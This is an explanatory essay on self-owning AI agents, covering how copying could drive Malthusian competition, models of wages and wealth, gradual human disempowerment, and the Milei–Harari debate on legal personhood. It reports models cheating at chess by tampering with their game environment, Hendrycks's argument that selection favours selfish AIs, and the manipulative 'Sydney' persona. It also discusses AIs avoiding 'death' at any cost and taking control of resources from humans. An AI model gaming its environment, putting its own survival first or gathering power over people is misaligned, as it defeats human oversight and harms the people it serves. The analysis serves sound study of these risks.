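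Better software also lets the same chips run more agents. Epoch AI calculates that over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so the same amount of computing could run almost twice as many agents as before.

Lo and Zhao avoid the problem by defining an "instance" as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. The growth rule works the same way if *k* is the price of a unit of compute. The scenario depends on how much compute AIs control and how much they earn with it, and the number of copies is a poor guide to either.

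### The Malthusian argument

If growth stops only when *r* has fallen to *c*, each copy ends up earning just enough to keep itself running. This is Malthusian competition, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, who thought human populations would grow until most people lived at subsistence level.

Hanson's version begins with an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which would depend on its wages. She might agree even if the copy had to start out in debt for its own hardware. Most lawyers might refuse, but a few who accepted could keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest that any one of them would work for. A large share of all contract lawyers could then be copies of the same person.

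Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* describes training one such worker, copying it a million times, and an economy that might double every few weeks. New computing capacity now takes nine months to double. Growth that fast would need chip factories and power stations to multiply at the same pace as the workers.

Bostrom explains why Malthus's prediction has failed for the past two centuries. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, and population growth has been limited because human reproduction is slow and most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Copying removes the first limit and might remove the second. Bostrom adds that a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

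Nick Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on "multipolar" scenarios, where no single agent takes over the world. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, if new minds draw on a common pool of resources when they are created, their numbers will probably grow until the pool is exhausted. This need not happen if each parent has to provide for its own copies, because a parent can stop copying itself while it is still rich.

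Self-owning AIs that paid for their own copies would meet that condition. Nothing would force them to keep copying themselves until *r* equalled *c*, and an AI might not want to multiply at all. Hanson's lawyer values company, and Bostrom's uploads include people who want many descendants, but an AI agent need not share either motive.

*Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)*, a forum post, is more optimistic about the end point. It argues that "supply meets demand" and "population meets its limit" describe the same process. Pet dogs, for example, are both a species that fills a niche and a product that people buy. On this view, AIs competing to serve humans would be no worse for those humans than AIs they owned, provided that property rights held. But the post makes this comparison for a world in which humans own all the capital. Self-owning AIs would own some of it, and more each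 year that they reinvested a surplus.

### Which AIs would come to outnumber the rest

Even if most self-owning AIs were unambitious, the descendants of a few ambitious ones could come to outnumber them. Suppose one AI in a hundred reinvests its whole surplus and grows by 10% a month, while the others reinvest half and grow by 5%. The descendants of the faster-growing AIs become the majority in about eight years, without any AI changing its behaviour. The others still exist and may be richer than before. Bostrom distinguishes this kind of defeat, in which a group's share of the total keeps shrinking, from one in which the group loses its resources and dies out. He doubts that the slower group could keep its property forever.

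*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes its conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AIs will meet all three conditions and that the most successful AIs will tend to be selfish. For example, an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", and will generally do better. In Hendrycks's account, competition between companies and between armed forces drives this process, so the AIs don't need to own anything.

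The assumption that AIs will differ looks safe, because developers already produce many different models. Bostrom thinks error-checking could make copying mistakes negligible, but he expects new variants to appear when minds learn, upgrade themselves or combine parts from one another.

Inheritance is less certain. To stay competitive, a self-owning AI would probably have to replace its model with a better one fairly often, and the new model's dispositions would come mostly from whoever trained it. The AI might therefore pass on its money, records and instructions without passing on its dispositions. Developers could interrupt the process this way, at least until AIs were training competitive models themselves. Hendrycks expects human influence over the next generation to weaken at that point.

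A self-owning AI could also reinvest the profits that a human owner might have taken out. Lenders could still demand repayment and governments could still tax the surplus, and each would reduce the AI's advantage by leaving it less to spend on growth.

Even if AIs had full freedom, the most eager copiers might not win. Hanson expected uploads that copied themselves wildly to become more numerous for a while and then lose out, because copies that earn less than they cost use up wealth. The survivors would be the uploads that earned the best long-term return, and they would spend on training, or even on leisure, if that raised their return.

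Two formal models disagree about whether such AIs would still be useful to humans. The pessimistic one, in Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), involves "mutant" machines. A sound machine makes exactly one replacement for itself, and a mutant makes slightly more. The mutants take over because buyers have only a noisy signal of how many machines a machine's parent made, so they nearly always miss a small enough excess. If buyers could read a machine's software perfectly, they would pay nothing for mutants, and firms would give the mutants too little electricity to spread.

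This happens even though humans own all the firms and can unplug any machine. But buyers in the model judge a machine by a single signal about its parent. An excess of 1% per generation would double a family line's size in about 70 generations, so if buyers kept records of whole lines, somebody would probably notice the growth.

Lo and Zhao find a reason for AIs to remain helpful to humans. Copies that share a model or a data centre can all fail at once and may then need humans to restore them. If humans mainly restore the copies that have helped them, being helpful works like insurance. A line of AIs that uses some of its resources to help humans can then grow faster in the long run than one that uses none.

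The protection is limited. Suppose that a shared failure happens in 2% of training-and-deployment cycles and that helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the fastest-growing AIs would then help humans at most 20% of the time, and even this assumes that humans never restore the wrong copies and that AIs can't restore themselves. Helping would disappear altogether if humans' accuracy fell below about 86%, or if AIs could restore about a fifth as many copies as humans could.

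The result changes if humans also reward helpful copies in normal times. Once the reward makes up for what copies lose by helping, the fastest-growing AIs in the model help all the time. Paying AIs for useful work is close to such a reward, as long as humans have the money.

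## What would competition with self-owning AIs do to human incomes and wealth?

Most people earn their money by working, and some also get it from things they own. Self-owning AIs could compete with people for both jobs and assets. An AI that does a job for less pushes down what a person can earn from it, and an AI that saves can buy land, shares and power stations that people would otherwise own. Economists have mostly studied competition for jobs, and have treated AI as equipment with human owners. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, writes in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2026) that the field has "barely begun" to think about AI as an actor in its own right. He had sketched a model of an economy with such AIs eight years earlier.

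### Korinek's economy of humans and machines

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) describes humans and machines alike as entities that supply labour and absorb resources to maintain themselves. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business. Economics textbooks, by contrast, treat humans as agents who work and consume, and machines as objects that humans invest in. In Korinek's account, whether or not the machines are conscious, each group grows if its members absorb more than their upkeep and shrinks if they absorb less.

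In the simplest version, the economy's output is

*Y* = *T*ᵅ (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

*T* is a fixed supply of land and energy, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivities. The owners of the land and energy receive a share α of output as rent. Because *T* is fixed, each extra worker, human or machine, adds less output than the one before.

Suppose, with invented figures, that rent takes half of output, that the land supports 1,000 people when there are no machines, and that a machine does the same work as a person for a quarter of the upkeep. The numbers of humans and machines then settle as follows:

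| Situation | People | Machines | Wage, as a share of what a person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| Humans own the land | 1,333 | 2,667 | 25% |
| Machines own the land | 0 | 16,000 | 12.5% |

When humans own the land, machines let it support a third more people, even though wages halve. Wages cover a quarter of what each person needs, and rent covers the rest. If machines became even cheaper, wages would fall further and the land would support even more people. When machines own the land, a person could still find work, but it would pay an eighth of what they need to survive.

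Who owns the machines makes surprisingly little difference here. In Korinek's two interpretations of the second row, humans might own everything, including the machines, or the machines might be "emancipated but broke", meaning they own themselves but earn only their upkeep. People lose out when machines acquire the land and energy. If ownership is divided, the result lies between the second and third rows.

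Korinek then lets machines become more productive without limit, which starts what he calls a Malthusian race. Human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. Humans keep all the income from land and energy. Korinek glosses this as no property rights for AIs.
2. AIs have no use for the scarce resources that go into the things people consume.
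3. AIs need something that only human labour can provide.

The second condition looks unlikely to hold, because farms and data centres both use land and energy. The third might hold for a while, for instance if AIs needed humans to restore them after a shared failure, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Law can most directly affect the remaining condition, ownership.

Humans start out owning all the land, so AIs would have to acquire it from them. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek suggests that AIs could do this legally by being more productive or more patient than people, or illegally by outwitting them or using force. In the feared scenario, AIs acquire land through patience, by reinvesting what humans would have spent.

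Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy without people would have no customers. A data-centre company buys chips, the chip maker buys electricity and robots, and the robot maker buys computing time from the data-centre company, so demand comes from the machines' upkeep and growth. This requires no market failure, unlike the spread of mutant machines that Hadfield and Koh describe. Today's economy is a long way from this. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, calculated that human consumption made up 68% of American spending in 2018 and investment in machines and other capital 18%, though he thinks the official figures undercount what machines absorb.

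The model describes long-run equilibria, which an economy might take centuries to reach, and does not predict when they would arrive. It also assumes that people multiply until they live at subsistence, which people in rich countries stopped doing long ago. A smaller human population would live well above subsistence if it owned the land, but if it owned nothing it would have only its wages, and it is harder to see what would keep those up.

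### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Optimism about wages usually rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle is correct, but it implies very little about how much people would be paid.

Suppose an AI chip can write ten reports or answer twenty phone calls in an hour, while a person can write a tenth of a report or answer two calls. The chip is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to answer one call, the chip could have written half a report, and the person only a twentieth of one. So they will get more done together if the person answers calls and the chip writes reports.

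By answering two calls in an hour, the person saves six minutes of chip time. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that time is worth 30 cents, so no employer will pay the person more than that per hour. Specialising in calls still helps the person, who would have earned only 3 cents writing reports. Both sides gain from trade, but the person doesn't earn enough to live on.

Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning any AI that can replace human workers in every task, could push wages below what people need to survive. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay that low for long, because workers die and the survivors become scarcer, which raises wages again. With AGI, wages can stay as low as the cost of running an AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person.

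Horses are the standard example of why comparative advantage may not protect workers. They must have kept a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that people now keep far fewer of them, mostly for entertainment. The comparison is fair for people who live only on wages, but it fits people with property less well, because horses owned nothing.

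Humans might not trade with very capable AIs at all, according to a model in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The model assumes a fixed stock of money that circulates between agents, so a buyer has to consider whether the money it spends will come back. With two agents, neither buys from the other unless buying at least doubles the benefit each gets from a dollar. With more agents, the less capable ones may buy nothing from the much more capable ones, and so get no benefit from them. But the model also fixes how much benefit each dollar buys, so sellers can't attract customers by cutting their prices. Sellers in a real market would do so, so low pay seems a more likely problem than no trade.

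### Wages on the way to full automation

Wages could rise for years before falling. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As machines become able to do harder tasks, the economy grows more productive, which raises wages, but workers also crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers them. Investment in new capital helps workers by making labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

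Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Business as usual: machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
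| A burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The size of the wage collapse depends on the numbers Korinek and Suh put into the model. With those numbers, wages fall to about 36% of their starting level and then stay there, while output in the 20-year scenario grows by 18% a year, doubling roughly every four years.

The timing is much less certain than the direction. Korinek's recent lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* includes a simulation in which wages do well until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then plummet. He also estimates that only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive work. With software agents alone, most jobs would still have a physical part that needs a person, so wages probably wouldn't collapse across the economy until there were capable robots. Societies could also reserve some jobs for humans,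 such as judge or priest. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing if there are enough of these jobs.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about what happens after AGI. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, separates "bottleneck" work, which growth requires, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live entertainment is probably supplementary. In the paper, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. Whatever work they do, they can't earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace them, as in the phone-call example.

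The amount of compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Eight billion brains would then perform at most about 10²⁸, whereas one estimate is that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴.

But Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to producing things in the old way, they would make as much as they used to. If their wages outside the zone were lower than that, the economy could increase its output by sending them there, which is impossible if markets are already efficient.

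Different starting points explain the apparent contradiction with Korinek and Suh. Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to one with no compute, and the workers in his model need no other equipment. Workers today use a lot of machinery, and a zone without AI would have to pay for it. In Korinek and Suh's model, the return on capital more than triples after full automation, so tools become much more expensive to rent. The wage falls to exactly what a worker could produce without machines. Pay could therefore fall far below today's level without violating Restrepo's guarantee.

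Restrepo acknowledges that the proof also fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them, but he thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply that earns 10% of income. They find that, even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years and labour is no longer scarce after about 25 years.

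Barnett expects technological progress to hold wages up for a time, possibly for many years after AGI arrives, but he expects scarce resources to push them down eventually. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He stresses that these guesses are only about wages. People could still live well on dividends, benefits or charity.

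### What happens to people who live on capital

If wages stop mattering much, human welfare depends on who owns the capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich tend to pull further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. In rich countries, capital's share of income has stayed between 20 and 40%.

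Robots that can use the hammers would end this. Capital's share of income would then rise towards 100%, and nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever started rich, saved the most and invested for the long term. Trammell and Patel are writing about human families and foundations. A self-owning AI would start poor, but it might save better than any family because it has no heirs to spend the money. They also mention that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy and keep to it.

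Many people would enter this competition without any wealth. About a quarter of Americans have none or are in debt overall, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would make an ordinary house much more valuable, since robot factories don't need houses. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is importing modern equipment for workers who have too little of it.

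Brian Albrecht complains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the essay involves so many separate questions that it's easy to lose track of the argument. Two of them are relevant to self-owning AIs. How easily machines can replace workers determines whether people can live on wages, and whether some investors earn higher returns than others helps determine how fast AIs' share of wealth would grow.

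### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

Suppose that AIs own 1% of the world's wealth and humans own the rest. The AIs' wealth grows by 20% a year and the humans' by 5%. The AIs catch up when

1 × 1.20ᵗ = 99 × 1.05ᵗ

which happens after about 34 years. By then human wealth has grown more than fivefold, so humans are far richer than before and own half of the total instead of 99%.

That assumes prices stay the same. Factories can make more phones and medicines as demand grows, but the amount of land is fixed. If land keeps the same share of total wealth, its price rises as fast as the total, which has grown tenfold by year 34. People with five times as much money can then buy only about half as much land. Their share of total wealth, rather than the amount they own, determines how much they can buy of anything in fixed supply.

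The effect on living standards depends on what share of their money people spend on land, energy and other things in fixed supply. The last two columns of the table show what human wealth can buy, compared with year 0, if that share is a tenth or a half and all other prices stay the same.

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share | Buying power (a tenth on fixed things) | Buying power (half on fixed things) |
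|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 263 | 38 | 87% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 34 | 520 | 492 | 51% | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 1,135 | 9,100 | 11% | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 1,849 | 56,348 | 3% | 9.9 | 0.8 |

The AIs behave the same way in both cases. In the first, people keep getting richer even as their share shrinks. In the second, their buying power peaks around year 30, and by year 54 they are worse off than when they started.

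Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of income goes to natural resources today, which supports the optimistic case. They think this share could stay low for a long time but expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually cover the planet. Food may become a problem earlier, because producing it takes a lot of energy. Korinek expects wages to fall faster than energy prices, so workers could find food harder to afford even as its price fell.

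The growth rates can't stay constant for 60 years either. Once AIs owned most of the economy, they would mainly compete with one another, and their returns would fall. That would slow the decline in humans' share, but the share would rise again only if humans began to save more than AIs did.

### Barnett's case for property rights

Barnett supports giving AIs economic rights even though he is pessimistic about wages. He responds to the Malthusian argument that population growth usually enriches existing inhabitants, because newcomers invent things, trade, and enlarge markets. As long as the newcomers respect property rights, the original inhabitants can become much richer while owning a smaller share of the total. When resources run short, rising prices also discourage the creation of more AI copies. He points out that humans would run out of resources too if they kept multiplying, since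 growth of 1% a year for 10,000 years would increase their population by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

The wealth example supports him for the first few decades, and the optimistic column supports him for longer. His comparison with human population growth is weaker, because human growth of one per cent a year leaves centuries for new technology and laws, while an AI population that doubled every few months would leave very little time for either.

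Prices also discourage copying less than he suggests. An AI that starts another copy pays for the copy's chips and electricity, but it doesn't compensate everyone else for the slight rise in electricity prices that results. In a simple market, landowners and power companies gain what their customers lose, so humans as a group may break even as long as they own the land and the power stations. People who own neither still lose, and all humans lose once AIs have bought the land and power stations.

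Another objection comes from Barnett's own work, which suggests that wages may well fall below subsistence. Property rights would then protect only people who have property. Giving AIs the right to own things would not help the quarter of Americans without wealth unless someone shared the gains with them. People may also want to keep control of their future and not accept a comfortable life as a substitute. Barnett's argument also assumes that AIs will keep respecting human property when they own nearly everything else.

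### What depends on AIs owning themselves

Wages can fall whether AIs own themselves or humans own them. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single typical household owns all the capital and receives all the profits, yet its wages still collapse. Labour's falling share of income in Restrepo's model and the growing inequality that Trammell and Patel describe don't require AIs to own themselves either. A tenant with no savings would face the same low wages and rising rent whoever owned the AIs, so refusing to let AIs own property would not protect that tenant.

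The decline in humanity's share of wealth depends on self-ownership. The scenario in Korinek's third row, in which machines own the land and no people are left, also requires AIs to control resources for themselves, though they might do so without legal rights.

This could happen through land sales without anyone being cheated. An AI might offer a farmer more for a field than any human would pay. If the farmer invests the money at the same return the AI earns, humans have lost nothing, but if the farmer spends it, humans have one field fewer and nothing to replace it. Korinek therefore suggests giving people some property on restricted terms, which he calls a "human reservation".

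Human-owned companies can also behave much like self-owning AIs. Korinek regards large technology firms as early examples of artificially intelligent agents, because they use huge resources to maintain and improve themselves while their shareholders have only limited control. Those shareholders can still sell their shares and spend the money.

People can also keep their shares in AI companies. In the wealth example, human wealth grows slowly because people spend their returns or earn less than AIs. If people put all their wealth into AI companies that earned the same 20% and spent a quarter of that return, their wealth would grow by 15% a year, and self-owning AIs would need about 108 years to catch up instead of 34.

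## How would a smaller share of the economy become a loss of control?

A group can own little of an economy and still control it. Governments own only part of their countries' wealth, but they can tax the rest, rewrite property law and dissolve companies. If humans kept those powers after AIs had come to own most things, the scenario would stop before its fifth link. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they lose every realistic means of getting it back. Relying on machines doesn't by itself meet either condition, just as an investor who leaves every trade to a fund manager can still dismiss the manager.

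### Why governments and companies have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without a sudden AI takeover. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't run without them. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so each has a reason to keep people fairly healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

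AI that did the work better and more cheaply would remove institutions' dependence on human workers. It would also weaken people's deliberate influence, since a strike puts no pressure on a company whose AI agents keep working. Even if every AI system did what its user asked, the institutions using them could have less and less reason to serve people in general.

The loss of control also doesn't require AI systems to have legal personhood. The paper mentions only briefly that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and nearly all of the mechanisms it describes would work even if humans owned every AI company.

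### Work, culture and the state

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for more than a century, and consumers do most of the spending. People therefore shape what the economy produces by doing the work and buying the results. If AI takes over the work, most people have less to spend, and companies turn to other buyers. Managers also come under pressure, because a firm that waits for a human to approve each decision loses business to one that doesn't. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to have soon, and employers would then replace them sooner.

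Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or benefits while most economic activity serves AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities. AIs might outbid them for land and energy, as in Korinek's model, or suppliers might stop making goods for them as their share of spending shrinks.

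Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. AIs that write, select and pass on material could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

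Sydney did little harm, and the cultural part of the argument is the most speculative. Taking an AI's advice isn't necessarily a loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, counts deferring to an AI as disempowering only if it has further effects, such as distorting a person's view of reality or leading them to value judgments that aren't really their own.

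The argument about the state has more historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, for instance to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives, and an automated force would not have that reason to refuse.

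Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it gets most of its income from sources such as oil and needs little from its citizens. AI could put other governments in the same position. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on people and 10% from taxes on AI companies. A general strike that halves the taxes people pay costs it 45% of its revenue. If the proportions are reversed, the same strike costs it 5%.

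*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich countries whose people have little say in government, so they are closer to examples of relative disempowerment. Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it had elected governments long before it found oil and is still a democracy. This is somewhat reassuring for other established democracies, though the comparison is limited because Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

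People might hope to use their political influence to protect their economic influence, for instance by voting for laws that save jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that economic power can also shape politics. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes. An AI company could likewise spend its profits on lobbying for more automation, which would bring it more profit. A government could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then rely less on employers and more on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

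### What a legal person can do besides trade

Economic rights can bring AIs political influence even without the vote. Brakel separates "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from the "thick" personhood of human citizens, which includes free speech and the vote. He classes companies as thin persons, but Leggett, in a 2021 paper that Kulveit and colleagues cite, observes that American companies also have rights to political speech and to fund political activity, without the morality and the laws that restrain a human.

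Under the US Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission, companies may spend unlimited amounts on political advertising that they don't coordinate with a candidate. Federal law still bars them from giving money directly to federal candidates. The court reasoned partly that a company is an association of citizens, who keep their right to speak when they act together. A company with no human owners isn't an association of citizens, so judges might treat it differently. But the court also relied on the public's interest in hearing political speech, whoever pays for it, and lawyers for such a company would probably cite that reasoning.

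Other kinds of influence need only money and ordinary company rights. A company can hire lobbyists, fund think tanks, or buy a newspaper and choose its editor. It can also sue. Brakel expects AIs with personhood to challenge even modest safeguards in court, such as a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content, and to win some cases. An AI company could prepare lawsuits very cheaply, and the agencies it sued would have to answer every one.

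Copying AI agents would strain rules that assume each participant is separate. Brakel argues that "one person, one vote" works only if nobody can mass-produce persons. Limits on donations have the same weakness. If a country let each donor give a campaign up to $5,000, ten thousand companies run by copies of the same model could give $50 million in total. Election law can treat companies under common control as one donor, but officials would have to find out who controls them, and copies might support the same candidate without anyone telling them to.

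A human-owned AI company could also do all of this, but its owner could call off the campaign, and could go to prison if it involved bribery.

### Harari's warning and Milei's reply

Milei's article "Argentina invites AI to break free" appeared in the Financial Times on 4 June 2026. Harari replied in the same newspaper four days later with "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents", according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). Harari accepts that non-human companies could create enormous wealth. In the passages La Nación quotes, he objects that legal personhood is an all-purpose key that would let AIs into financial, economic and political systems. A company without humans could presumably donate to election campaigns.

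Harari's *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), the Italian version of the article, describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek played chess against a powerful program and often cheated by tampering with the game environment when they detected that they were going to lose. Harari asks readers to imagine that the game is market competition and the environment is their own country. He expects AI companies to be expert at finding legal loopholes and hard to deter from crime. A human chief executive fears ten years in prison even more than bankruptcy, but prison would not deter an AI. Harari thinks an AI might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it.

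Milei used the Dutch East India Company as a model, because limited liability helped make Amsterdam a centre of world trade. Harari replies that the worst effects fell on Jayakarta, now Jakarta. The company captured the port in 1619, burned it, and built Batavia in its place as the headquarters of an Asian empire run for its shareholders. Indonesians won their independence only in the late 1940s, after a long struggle. Harari fears that a country that grants AIs personhood could become an "AI-state", where non-human companies govern in practice and people find it even harder to rebel than Indonesians did.

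Milei published his full reply, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), on 18 June. He argues that personhood gives an organisation a net worth and puts its legal relationships in one place. If AI-run firms are riskier, their victims have even more need of assets they can claim. Humans exploit loopholes too, and he doubts that anyone suggested abolishing companies even after the Enron scandal. He also sees a contradiction in Harari's view of punishment. If bankruptcy is like death for an AI, the AI has more to lose than an executive who risks prison, so it should be more careful to obey the law.

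Milei thinks AI will make it easier to start a business, which should lead to more and smaller firms. He worries more about the political power of governments than of companies, because companies have to compete with one another while governments have a monopoly. He points out that the Dutch state had given the East India Company the right to administer territory, use military force and sign treaties. An ordinary company has no such rights, and the law can dissolve it or seize its assets.

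Milei and Harari could both be right about punishment. An AI company with $10 million in the bank would risk a lot by breaking the law to earn another $100,000, which fits Milei's argument. If it were about to go bankrupt, it would have little to lose from a fraud that might save it, which fits Harari's. Bankruptcy might not deter an AI at all if its copies could carry on in other companies.

Milei is also right that having a company to sue helps victims, but this doesn't protect against lawful lobbying, which gives no one grounds to sue. His history of the Dutch East India Company is sound too, but a state that once delegated its powers to a company could do so again, and a rich company could lobby for them. He is less convincing when he predicts that the economy in a world of haves and have-nots would stop for lack of demand, since Korinek shows that machines can buy from one another.

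Milei's fear of governments fits well with Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A state that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and policed its people with machines would have the monopoly he worries about and fewer reasons to use it with restraint.

### Could voters or owners keep control?

However rich AIs became, humans would still have the votes, and voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies or dissolves them. Pensioners are an encouraging example, since most of them no longer work and no army drafts them, yet politicians in rich democracies compete for their support because they vote. But pensioners live in societies that depend on the work of younger people, who expect to retire themselves. If the economy needed nobody's work, humans as a whole would have no such allies.

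Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. The laws could become too complicated for people to understand, and the boards that oversaw AI decisions might need other AIs to explain those decisions.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond. People may notice an AI takeover or a coup only when it is too late, but they could watch gradual disempowerment develop, understand it better than anyone can today, and use powerful AI to help fix it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing may not be enough, because any country or company that holds back could lose out to those that don't. People would also need to know what to look for, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions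 that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks scenarios of gradual loss of control leave out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback loops in these scenarios only ever make things worse. The scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have always fought over new technologies and changed their course. He expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the AI arrives.

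Opposition would have public support. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and only 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but humans could still lose a conflict. Humans would have a better chance early on, while strikes still cost employers money and the police are still human.

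Owners might keep control even if voters lost it. If every AI faithfully served its owner, people could hand over the daily decisions and still choose the goals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake" if the AI is aligned, meaning it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this kind of alignment is enough, because many AIs would work for companies and governments whose interests differ from the public's. An AI that faithfully served a tobacco company would sell more cigarettes, and people who owned no shares would have no say in what it did.

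An AI that owns itself has no owner to obey, so making AIs loyal to their owners can't keep it under control. Personhood matters more here than in the rest of the argument because it could leave no human entitled to give the AI orders.

Wealth also doesn't always bring power. Under President Suharto, ethnic Chinese Indonesians owned much of the country's big private business but held few political offices, and in May 1998 rioters attacked their shops and homes. A minority of rich AIs might depend on the human majority's goodwill in the same way. But Chinese Indonesians relied for protection on soldiers and police they didn't control. If AIs did the work of soldiers and police, they might not need anyone's goodwill.

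The same history is a warning to humans, who would start as the rich minority. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Barnett on peaceful disempowerment

Barnett takes a more hopeful lesson from the aristocrats. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. The aristocracy lost its dominance, but many aristocrats got richer by investing in industry, and people don't generally regard the change as bad. He would not count the loss of power as peaceful if AIs stole humanity's wealth, took away all human rights or made the planet uninhabitable.

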